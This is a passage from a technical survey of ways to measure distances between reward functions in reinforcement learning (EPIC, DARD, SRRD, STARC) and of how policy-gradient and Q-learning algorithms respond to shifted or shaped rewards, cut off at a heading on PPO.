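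Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on an agent that avoids bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. One of their rewards was correct for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. With random data, DARD gave it a distance of 0 in both tasks, while EPIC gave 0.64 with the balls and 0.53 with the arm. With the balls, EPIC also gave a regression model a distance of 0.69, although policies trained on it did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. When the researchers trained the regression model on random pairs of states, as EPIC requires, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014.

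In the arm task, policies trained on the regression model had a return of 82, against 33 for the preference model. EPIC wrongly placed the preference model closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ordered the models correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression model and 0.064 for the preference model, but that gap is small given the large difference in return.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions, since a step that is impossible during training may become possible later. DARD lacks this protection and assumes the environment will stay much the same. It also works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is the distance to a goal. Noise in the reward model can then outweigh the real differences.

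### Transitions missing from the data

A dataset may lack many transitions, because some are impossible and others were never sampled. In a 10-by-10 grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies what happens when rewards are known only for the transitions in a sample. The usual approximation of EPIC adds up the known rewards but divides by a count that includes the missing transitions, so a missing reward counts as 0.

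For example, if the step from right to left is missing from our pure shaping reward, the estimated average for leaving the right state is −0.5/2 = −0.25 instead of −0.75. The canonical form's value for moving right is then 0.125 instead of 0, so some shaping remains.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this effect with eight states and 1,000 random shapings of one reward, which should all have the same canonical form. The standard deviation of one canonical reward was 0 when the sample included every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

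The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the next states that actually follow in the data. This alone would not remove all the shaping, because the different averages no longer run over the same states. SRRD adds four more averages, taken one step further ahead, to cancel the remaining shaping. Two of its averages still combine states that may not follow each other, but at least some of those combinations are likely to be in the sample.

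They also prove upper bounds on the leftover shaping, assuming that almost no transitions are missing from the averages over states that do follow each other. The bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. They apply to the relative error divided by the number of terms in each formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, so part of SRRD's advantage comes from dividing by a larger number.

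The experiments are stronger evidence. In 20-by-20 versions of a grid and of the bouncing balls task, the researchers drew samples from two equivalent rewards, whose distance should be 0. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD approached 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC. When agents could only move to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance without a canonical form.

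In another test, the researchers used each distance to guess which agent a reward function belonged to, based on the most similar rewards with known agents. They tested four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II's own game score as the reward, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, against 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. For rewards inferred from behaviour, the gaps were often only one or two percentage points. The test doesn't show whether SRRD predicts regret better.

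SRRD and DARD take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 1,000 samples for each average, EPIC requires on the order of a million reward evaluations, while SRRD and DARD require on the order of a billion.

### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues describe another canonical form, which comes from treating the environment as a network with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. In ordinary calculus on such a network, the gradient of Φ along an arrow is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). They include the discount factor in this definition, so the gradient becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term.

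Curl also carries over from calculus, in a discounted version: the return of one two-step path minus that of another with the same start and end. For pure shaping, this difference is always 0. In the two-state example, staying on the left twice earns 0, and going right and back earns 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Under the reward of 1 for moving right, the two paths earn 0 and 1, so this reward can't be pure shaping.

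The divergence of a reward at a state is the weighted total reward on outgoing arrows minus γ times the weighted total on incoming arrows, with a weight chosen for each arrow. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a divergence-free reward and a shaping term. Each shaping class therefore contains exactly one divergence-free member, which can serve as its representative. This member also has the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards in the class.

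The table shows four members of one class, starting from the reward of 1 for moving right. An agent would rank all policies the same way under each.

| Transition | Original | EPIC, equal probabilities | EPIC, 90% right | Divergence-free, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | −0.375 | −0.495 | −0.4 |
| Left to right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.055 | 0.3 |
| Right to left | 0 | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.2 |
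| Right to right | 0 | −0.125 | −0.045 | −0.1 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.313 | 0.414 | 0.3 |

A small sum of squares is useful because it tightens EPIC's regret bound, which grows with ‖R_A‖₂, the norm of the true reward. Shaping the true reward changes this norm but neither the regret nor the distance, so the bound holds for every shaped version and is tightest for the version with the smallest norm.

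Jenner and colleagues compare the choice of a representative to gauge fixing in physics. For example, adding a gradient to the vector potential leaves the magnetic field unchanged, and physicists often pick one potential by requiring zero divergence. Similarly, adding certain terms to the Lagrangian, the function that determines how a mechanical system moves, does not change the motion. The Lagrangian corresponds to the reward function, and its integral along a path corresponds to the return. The analogy is imperfect because mechanics has continuous time and no chance events.

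The divergence-free form needs rewards only for arrows in the network, so a designer doesn't have to specify rewards for teleportation. It also stays within the shaping class. DARD can fall outside that class because its last term depends jointly on s and s′, and there may be no potential that reproduces it. The STARC metrics in the next section address further weaknesses of both EPIC and DARD.

The weights still have to be chosen, as do EPIC's distributions. Equal weights may seem natural when there are finitely many transitions, but with continuous states, what counts as equal depends on the variables used to describe the state. For example, a uniform distribution over an object's speed is not uniform over its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed. Jenner and colleagues therefore make the weights an explicit part of the definition.

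## STARC metrics and the regret they bound

EPIC is unaffected by potential shaping and changes of scale, but it is affected by S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In a known environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by these three kinds of change. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, that are unaffected by all three.

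### The three steps

A STARC metric first applies a canonicalization c to each reward function. It must be linear, it may change a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and it must give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these ways. The next step divides the canonical form by its size, measured with a norm n:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

If the canonical form is 0 everywhere, it stays unchanged. The last step is to measure the distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂), using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

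One choice of norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Another is the gap in expected return between the best and the worst policy, which rescales every reward so that this gap is 1. With Euclidean length in both steps and a factor of 1/2, the distance is

d = √((1 − cos θ)/2),

where θ is the angle between the two canonical forms. This is EPIC's formula with a cosine in place of the correlation. It gives 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for exact opposites. A reward that makes all policies equally good has distance 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

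### Two canonicalizations of the robot's reward

Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) needs a fixed policy, which can be any policy at all. If V is that policy's value function under R, the canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

Averaging over the next state S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V by Φ, so the two V terms cancel the shaping. VAL turns every reward function into its advantage function under the fixed policy.

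Take the robot at the slow charger, where it can cross, charge slowly or stand idle, and let the fixed policy choose among the three at random. Its value V at the slow charger satisfies

V = [18 + (1 + 0.9V) + 0.9V] / 3,

so V ≈ 15.83. Crossing then has an advantage of 18 − 15.83 = 2.17. If the fixed policy always crossed instead, the canonical form would be 0 for crossing and −0.8 for charging slowly, the advantage we found for the robot at the start.

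A second canonicalization picks the member of the class with the smallest Euclidean length. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one such member exists. For the robot, potentials of about 9.92 at the slow charger and 11.14 at the fast one produce this member. In an environment without chance events, it is the divergence-free form of Jenner and colleagues, computed with equal weights over only the possible transitions.

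| Action | Original reward | VAL, random policy | Smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 2.17 | 0.10 |
| Charge slowly | 1 | −0.58 | 0.01 |
| Stand idle | 0 | −1.58 | −0.99 |
| Stay at the fast charger | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 7.54 | 1.78 |

The smallest-norm form gives tighter regret bounds, but finding it takes too much computation in most environments. VAL needs only an estimate of one policy's values and some sampled transitions, not a formula for the transition probabilities, so it can be used wherever reinforcement learning can.

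When a language model answers a prompt x with a response y, the episode ends immediately and no later value remains. VAL then reduces to

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

where Y is a response drawn from the fixed policy. It subtracts the policy's average reward for the prompt. If the fixed policy is the reference policy, this is the mean-centring that turned the rewards 2 and 0 into 1 and −1.

DPO's choice of zero isn't linear, so it is not a canonicalization in this sense. Doubling the rewards 2 and 0 changes DPO's form from 0.57 and −1.43 to 0.67 and −3.33 rather than doubling it, so dividing each form by its norm would not make them equal. A STARC metric treats the original and doubled rewards as the same, although under a KL penalty with β = 1, doubling them raises the best policy's share of good responses from 88% to 98%.

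### Upper and lower bounds on regret

So far, regret has meant the true reward lost by following some policy instead of the best one. Skalse and colleagues define it more broadly, because training often starts from a mediocre policy and stops before reaching the best. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under the true reward R₁ and the learned reward R₂. If a developer replaces π₁ with π₂, where J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), the regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues compare this regret with the range of J₁, which is the difference in expected true return between the best and worst policies.

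They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such replacements,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

They call it complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some replacement loses at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if each makes all policies equally good. Every STARC metric is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. The constants depend on the environment and the metric, but not on the rewards.

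For the upper bound, suppose the standardized rewards s(R₁) and s(R₂) differ by at most ε on every transition. Any policy's returns under the two then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy whose return under s(R₂) is at least as high can therefore lower the return under s(R₁) by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the norm of R₁'s canonical form converts this bound to the units of R₁. The range of J₁ is also a norm on canonical forms, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, so using the range instead changes the bound only by a constant factor.

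The argument for the lower bound is geometric. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which lists how often it makes each transition. Each reward function defines a direction in the set of these measures in which return increases fastest. If the directions for R₁ and R₂ differ, we can draw a line through the set along which return stays constant under R₂ but falls under R₁. The set contains a small ball, so there is always room for a line of some fixed length. Return under R₁ falls faster when the angle between the directions is larger, and this angle is at least a constant times the STARC distance.

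The robot example contains such a walk if the learned reward gives −1 instead of 1 for slow charging and otherwise matches the true reward. Under the learned reward, a policy that crosses with probability 1/19 at each step and otherwise charges slowly has a return of 0, as does standing idle forever. Under the true reward, the first policy has a return of 12.86 and idling has a return of 0, so switching from the first policy to idling loses 12.86, or 71% of the range of 18. No other switch loses more without lowering the learned return. Crossing immediately is best under both rewards, so comparing only the best policies would have shown no regret.

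### Different representatives, different numbers

Suppose two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. The largest possible regret, as a share of the range, is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂. Hence d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂, and the same argument with the roles swapped bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁, so the two distances are bilipschitz equivalent. All STARC metrics are sound and complete, so they are equivalent to each other and to any other sound and complete distance.

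If a learning algorithm's rewards approach the true reward under one STARC metric as the amount of data grows, they approach it under every STARC metric, whichever representative is chosen. But the choice of representative can change the distance between two particular rewards, and which of two candidates is nearer to the true reward. The table compares three learned rewards with the robot's original one, using the formula with the angle θ. The last column assumes that the robot starts at the slow charger.

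| Learned reward | Distance with VAL | Distance with smallest norm | Largest regret, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards × 3, plus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Slow charging earns −1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 71% |
| The fast charger earns 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 50% |

Under VAL, the reward with the changed slow charger is slightly nearer, but under the smallest-norm form it is much further away. In this example, the smallest-norm distance ranks the candidates by their largest regret, but no theorem guarantees that it always will. The constants in the equivalence can also be large, so the equivalence is little help to a researcher choosing between two imperfect reward models.

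### What EPIC guarantees and what it leaves out

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete, and neither is any similar distance whose canonicalization removes only shaping. The slippery floor shows why soundness fails. Its rewards of −1000 for arriving and +4000 for slipping back average 0. If the true reward is the robot's usual rewards plus these two, and the learned reward negates the usual rewards but keeps these two, the two functions rank all policies in opposite order. But their EPIC distance is close to 0, because the huge shared rewards dominate the correlation and no shaping removes them. In VAL the shared rewards average out, which leaves exact opposites at a distance of 1.

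The EPIC regret bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds here, because it multiplies the distance by the norm of the true reward rather than by the range of its returns. The norm in this example is in the thousands, so even a tiny distance allows regret as large as the full range. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to measure regret against the range, since a loss of 5 is severe if no policy could have gained more than 6. The original EPIC bound also covers only the optimal policies for the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues extend it to any switch from one policy to another that does at least as well under the learned reward, but the extended bound still uses the norm.

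EPIC is not complete because some rewards rank policies the same way in every environment even though shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. In an earlier example, two reward functions gave 1 and 0.5 to the two outcomes of a single action, but in opposite order. EPIC assigns these rewards a positive distance, although optimizing one instead of the other can never cause regret.

Gleave and colleagues point out that a distance computed from the rewards alone cannot give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because in some environments all policies do equally well. A STARC metric avoids this problem by using a different canonicalization for each environment. If a reward makes all policies equally good in an environment, its canonical form there is 0.

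EPIC was designed for learned rewards that will be used in environments nobody has seen, where its sensitivity to S′-redistribution is an advantage. The robot's original rewards for arriving and slipping are both 0. If they are changed to −1000 and +4000, the STARC distance from the original reward is 0 when 80% of attempts succeed, but a success rate of 81% is enough to change the best policy. The EPIC distance would be large even at 80%.

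Skalse and colleagues reply that a researcher can compute the STARC distance with the transitions of the environment where the agent will work. This works for a simulator or a system already in operation, but not for a robot going into homes that nobody can sample from in advance. For such a robot, EPIC's weaker bound, which holds in all environments that its coverage distribution covers well, may be more useful than a tight bound for a different environment. The case for STARC is stronger when the researcher will use the reward in an environment that is already available.

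DARD uses the environment's dynamics but lacks both the proofs and EPIC's protection. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound. Applying DARD's canonicalization twice can give a different result from applying it once, so the first application doesn't always produce a representative. The canonicalization's last term also includes impossible transitions, so DARD isn't complete in every environment. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, an agent moves around a cycle of three states whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions are 0 on every possible step but differ on impossible ones, where each rewards a different action. All policies earn 0 under both reward functions, yet the DARD distance between the two functions is positive.

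### Experiments on random environments

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew two random reward functions at a time and compared the first with 16 steps along the straight line towards the second, which gave 49,152 pairs in total. Without these steps, nearly all pairs would have been unrelated, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For each pair, they measured how much each reward's best policy lost under the other reward, as a share of the range, and averaged the two losses.

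The experiments covered 223 distances, most of which combine a canonicalization, a norm to divide by and a metric. The table gives the correlation with regret, first with Euclidean length used for both the norm and the metric, and then for the best combination tested.

| Canonicalization | Removes | Euclidean length | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | shaping | 0.778 | 0.830 |
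| Smallest norm, shaping only | shaping | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| DARD | shaping | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | shaping | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | shaping and S′-redistribution | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With Euclidean length, the four forms that remove only shaping have correlations within 0.004 of each other, so the choice of representative from the shaping class made almost no difference. Removing S′-redistribution as well raised the correlation by more than 0.07. VAL also did better than EPIC's form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric.

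The norms matter too. The distance with the highest correlation, 0.876, isn't a STARC metric, because it removes only shaping. Its metric weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions get zero weight, which may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution. A badly matched norm and metric lowered the correlation for EPIC's form to 0.052. VAL was less sensitive, and its correlation never fell below 0.70 with any normalization, but it reached only 0.17 without normalization.

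The method of generating rewards probably favours VAL. Each of the 32 possible next states had an independent random reward, so the rewards contained a lot of variation that averages out. Designers usually write rewards that depend much less on chance outcomes, and the gap could be smaller for those.

The STARC paper also reports a test of VAL on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, with continuous states and actions. The distances were estimated from samples and leave out the factor of 1/2, so they range from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from the true reward, a reward with a second target 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, but the correct values for the shaped and negative rewards are 0 and 2. Sampling noise makes rewards look less related than they are, whether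 they agree or disagree. Estimates like these can rank reward models, but using them in a regret bound would be misleading.

### Later uses

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for evaluating reward models without training a policy when the true rewards are available. Researchers still use EPIC even though it has a successor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used it to check whether methods that revise a reward function over many rounds bring it closer to a benchmark's own reward. All the methods produced rewards much closer to the benchmark's than chance would, but further rounds brought them no closer. EPIC distance was also nearly uncorrelated with the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on a set of robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 on simulated locomotion and control tasks in MuJoCo.

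Such a result is compatible with EPIC's regret bound, which is uninformative at large distances. The setup may also have hidden a relationship, because the transitions came from a single competent policy per task and the researchers stopped training early based on the benchmark score, which affected the rewards they kept.

STARC has had more influence on theory. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses it to study how wrong an inferred reward can be when the researcher has a wrong model of the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour provides the data. The paper uses the smallest-norm canonicalization and the formula with the factor of 1/2. A model is ε-robust to another kind of behaviour if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one when the demonstrator behaves that way.

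For softmax demonstrators, the model is robust to a deviation if and only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward at most ε from its true one. A wrong weight on the entropy bonus meets this condition with ε = 0 because it only rescales the inferred reward.

A model that assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the canonical forms. Suppose a researcher assumes γ = 0.9. With that discount factor, the robot's reward produces the same behaviour as a version shaped with a potential of 10,000 at the fast charger and 0 at the slow one. But for an agent with γ = 0.91, this shaping leaves an extra penalty of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 on every step that ends at the fast charger. A smaller error in γ would have the same effect with a larger potential. Skalse and Abate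 prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities, using S′-redistribution instead of shaping.

Even with a correct model of the demonstrator, the inferred reward can be far from the true one if the researcher knows the demonstrator's policy only approximately, as anyone working from a limited sample does. A softmax robot behaves almost identically whether its rewards are multiplied by 0.001 or by −0.001, yet the two resulting rewards are at distance 1. This is partly because a STARC metric normalizes rewards, which discards how strongly the demonstrator prefers one outcome to another. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but before normalization the policies differ very little in value under either reward.

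These are worst cases, like the earlier results on transfer, and prior knowledge of the true reward could rule some of them out. Skalse and Abate also call STARC metrics "quite strong" and mention weaker distances as an option.

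## When an algorithm learns differently from equivalent rewards

Two reward functions with a STARC distance of 0 rank all policies the same way in a given environment, but agents trained on them can still end up with different policies. A training algorithm computes its updates from the reward values themselves, usually a few samples at a time, and often stops before it reaches the best policy. We call an algorithm invariant if it makes the same updates for every reward function in an equivalence class. Many common algorithms are not invariant, even when the reward functions differ only by a constant.

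### A bandit with two arms

A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose the better of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent picks the better arm with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is its only parameter. θ starts at 0, so p starts at 1/2.

Policy gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the expected reward. The agent doesn't know this direction, so it estimates it from the arm a it picked and the reward r it received:

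r · d log π(a)/dθ.

The derivative is 1 − p for the better arm and −p for the other, or 0.5 and −0.5 at the start. We now add 100 to both rewards.

| Rewards | Estimate after picking the better arm | Estimate after picking the other arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 |

The averages agree because the derivative averages to zero, so a constant multiplied by it contributes nothing. With exact gradients, training would be identical under both rewards, but with single samples it is very different. At a learning rate of 0.1, picking the better arm once raises its probability from 50% to 51.2% under the original rewards and to 99.4% under the shifted ones. Picking the worse arm once leaves the better arm's probability at 50% under the original rewards but cuts it to 0.7% under the shifted ones. The agent will then pick the worse arm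 almost every time, and each pick lowers θ a little further.

Averaging over many samples before each update would help, but the agent would need about 40,000 times as many samples under the shifted rewards to reach the same precision as under the original ones. The standard deviation of the estimate is 50.25 under the shifted rewards and 0.25 under the original ones.

The usual remedy is a baseline, a number b that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before it computes the estimate. This doesn't change the average estimate as long as b doesn't depend on which arm the agent picked. A common choice is the policy's average reward, which is 0.5 here, or 100.5 if we add 100 to the rewards. In both cases, the two possible estimates are 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.25.

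Raising all rewards by 100 has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 100, so training on rewards of 101 and 100 without a baseline is the same as training on 1 and 0 with a baseline of −100. Experiments with different baselines therefore also show how an agent learns from different members of one equivalence class.

### Baselines and premature commitment

Baselines are usually justified as a way to reduce variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tests whether they have other effects by comparing baselines with equal variance. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, with its minimum at some value b∗, so b∗ + 1/2 and b∗ − 1/2 give equally noisy estimates.

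One experiment used a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent initially had about an 88% chance of picking the worst arm and less than a 1% chance of picking the best. It learned by natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the arm the agent picked. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the arm that pays 0.7, as did some with b∗, the least noisy choice.

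The difference comes from the sign of r − b, the reward minus the baseline. If the baseline is below an arm's reward, picking that arm makes it more probable, even if the arm is poor. The agent is then likely to pick it again and make it more probable still. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most picks make the chosen arm less probable, so the agent keeps trying the others. It learns more slowly but is less likely to get stuck on a poor arm.

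An agent can get permanently stuck on the worse arm. With two arms that pay 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which is the same as paying 2 and 1 with no baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes. Chung and colleagues prove that under any fixed negative baseline, the agent picks the worse arm forever with positive probability, whereas any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 guarantees that it learns to pick the better one. Without a baseline, the agent is therefore guaranteed to learn the better arm from rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 but not from rewards of 2 and 1.

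With three arms, a baseline between the best and second-best rewards gives the same guarantee, although it can be noisier than b∗. Choosing such a baseline requires roughly knowing the rewards of the best arms, which the agent is trying to learn.

These permanent failures depend on natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient with two arms, Chung and colleagues prove convergence to the better arm, but they also find that a negative baseline can keep the agent near the worse arm for a long time. The agent can also avoid permanent failure by picking arms with a separate policy that tries every arm often enough, and correcting the updates for the difference between the two policies. It then learns the best arm with any bounded baseline.

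Environments with many states show similar behaviour. In a grid of four rooms, the two rooms next to the start contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contained one worth 1. With a baseline 1 below b∗, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. The agent earned more with higher baselines, but never fully converged to the best policy. The researchers computed the Q-values exactly, so errors in learned values can't explain the difference.

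In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) explain why the policy's average reward is a good baseline. Suppose that, by bad luck, the agent keeps picking the same inferior arm. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the combined probability of the other arms shrinks exponentially with the number of picks, so fast that the agent may never try another arm.

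With the average reward as the baseline, the updates shrink as the agent comes to pick one arm nearly every time, because its average reward approaches that arm's reward and r − b approaches 0. After t picks, the probability of trying another arm has fallen no faster than 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent is guaranteed to try another arm eventually. Mei and colleagues prove that it then converges to the best arm with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't explain the convergence.

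Convergence can still be very slow. In one simulation with 20 arms and noisy rewards, the agent started with 88% of its probability on an arm worth 0.95, while the best arm was worth 0.97. It needed about 8 million updates to move away from the inferior arm.

Using the average reward as the baseline b has another advantage. Adding a constant to every reward changes b by the same amount, so r − b stays the same. A policy gradient method that uses the exact average is therefore invariant to such shifts. The proof by Mei and colleagues assumes the exact average, but in practice an agent has to learn it, and its initial estimate matters.

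### Shaping and starting values

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Wiewiora proved that Q-learning makes the same updates whether we shape the reward with a potential Φ or leave the reward alone and raise every initial Q(s, a) by Φ(s).

Two agents learn on the earlier chain s₀ → s₁ → goal, with γ = 0.9, potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. The first agent receives the shaped rewards and starts with all its Q-values at 0. Its first step earns 0.25, so its target is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.25 and its estimate rises by 0.125. The second agent receives the original rewards and starts with Q-values equal to the potentials. Its first step earns 0, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is 0.25 above its starting value of 0.2, so its estimate also rises by 0.125.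 The two estimates still differ by 0.2, the potential of s₀, and will continue to do so as long as both agents have the same experiences.

To also behave alike, the agents must choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values in a state, which the potential leaves unchanged. Most common selection rules meet this condition, including softmax, always taking the action with the highest Q-value, and usually taking that action but occasionally a random one. The result covers Q-learning and several related methods that store a separate value for each state and action. It does not cover potentials that change over time.

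Shaping therefore speeds up or slows down learning in the same way that starting Q-values do. Wiewiora points out that starting values matter a lot when the agent has to find a goal. If they are too low, the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are high enough and the environment is deterministic, the search takes only polynomial time, because each action at first turns out worse than its Q-value predicted, which leads the agent to try the others.

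Adding a constant to every reward has a similar effect. A shift of +1 with γ = 0.99 is shaping with a potential of 1/(0.99 − 1) = −100, so the agent learns as if its Q-values had started 100 lower. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that a positive shift makes an agent conservative. The estimates for actions it has tried rise towards the shifted values, while those for untried actions stay low, so it keeps choosing actions it has already tried. This helps when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates by acting. A negative shift encourages exploration.

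Müller and Kudenko studied how starting values decide whether shaping helps at all. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update for an action moves its estimate towards r′ + γQ₀, where r′ is the shaped reward. The estimate therefore rises only if

r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

A helpful potential puts good steps above this threshold and bad steps below it. If all steps are on the same side, the agent can't tell good steps from bad ones after trying each once. Even V∗, the ideal potential, can fail for this reason. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents with V∗ as the potential converged quickly when their Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when the Q-values started at 1 or −1.

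Designers can correct a mismatch by shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by the same amount. This adds a constant b to the reward of every step except the last and never changes the best policy. In another grid experiment, with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1, for which the matching values of b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, only the agent with the matching b learned the best policy within 250,000 steps.

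The correction can cause problems when episodes end. When every step gave a reward of −1 and the Q-values started at 0, the matching b was 1, which lowered the potentials by 20. Terminal states keep a potential of 0, so ending an episode anywhere brings a bonus of about 20. Training also treated reaching the time limit as an ending. Some agents learned the best policy quickly, but others kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time.

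The idea also applied to DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. An untrained network's estimates were mostly between −1 and 1, so the formula mainly has to compensate for the reward per step. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and every step costs 1, b = 1 gave the best policies, and the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright, the agent learned faster than without shaping when b was 0 or negative, but failed almost completely when b was positive.

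### Reward centring in continuing tasks

A table can hold large Q-values as easily as small ones, but a neural network may have to learn a large constant before it can represent the small differences that determine the best action. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied this problem in continuing tasks, which never end. In such tasks, the value of a state is roughly

(average reward per step)/(1 − γ) + (how much better than average the state is).

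Their example is a process that cycles through three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other steps earn 0, so the average reward per step is 1. Centring means subtracting this average from every reward.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
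| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

If we add 100 to every reward, the uncentred values at γ = 0.99 rise by 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000. An error of 0.1% in these values would be about 10, while the largest difference between the values of two states is about 2. The centred values don't change, because the average reward also rises by 100.

An agent doesn't know the average reward in advance but can keep a running estimate. In a test with seven states in a row and an average reward of 0.25, centring with this estimate made the errors in the learned values fall much faster than without centring. The final error was slightly higher because the estimate kept moving. A running average works less well when the agent learns about one policy while following another, because it averages the rewards of the policy being followed. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate in that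 case with the same prediction errors that train the values. An estimate that is wrong by k leaves an offset of k/(1 − γ) in every value, but an agent without centring in effect uses a fixed estimate of 0, which is wrong by the full average reward.

Naik and colleagues report that standard methods do much worse when a constant is added to every reward, and that centred methods are unaffected. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested this on a larger scale, with five well-known algorithms and 21 tasks based on simulated robots and Atari games. All five algorithms did poorly when the rewards shared a large offset or when γ was close to 1. Centring improved performance in many tasks, maintained it in the others, and made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. Centred agents still got worse as γ approached 1, though much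 less sharply than uncentred ones, whereas in the smaller tests by Naik and colleagues they did equally well in the long run.

Wan and colleagues limit the offset tests to continuing tasks because a constant shift in an episodic task can change the best policy. A per-prompt offset doesn't change a language model's best policy, but it can still affect how the training algorithm behaves.

### PPO and the per-prompt offset

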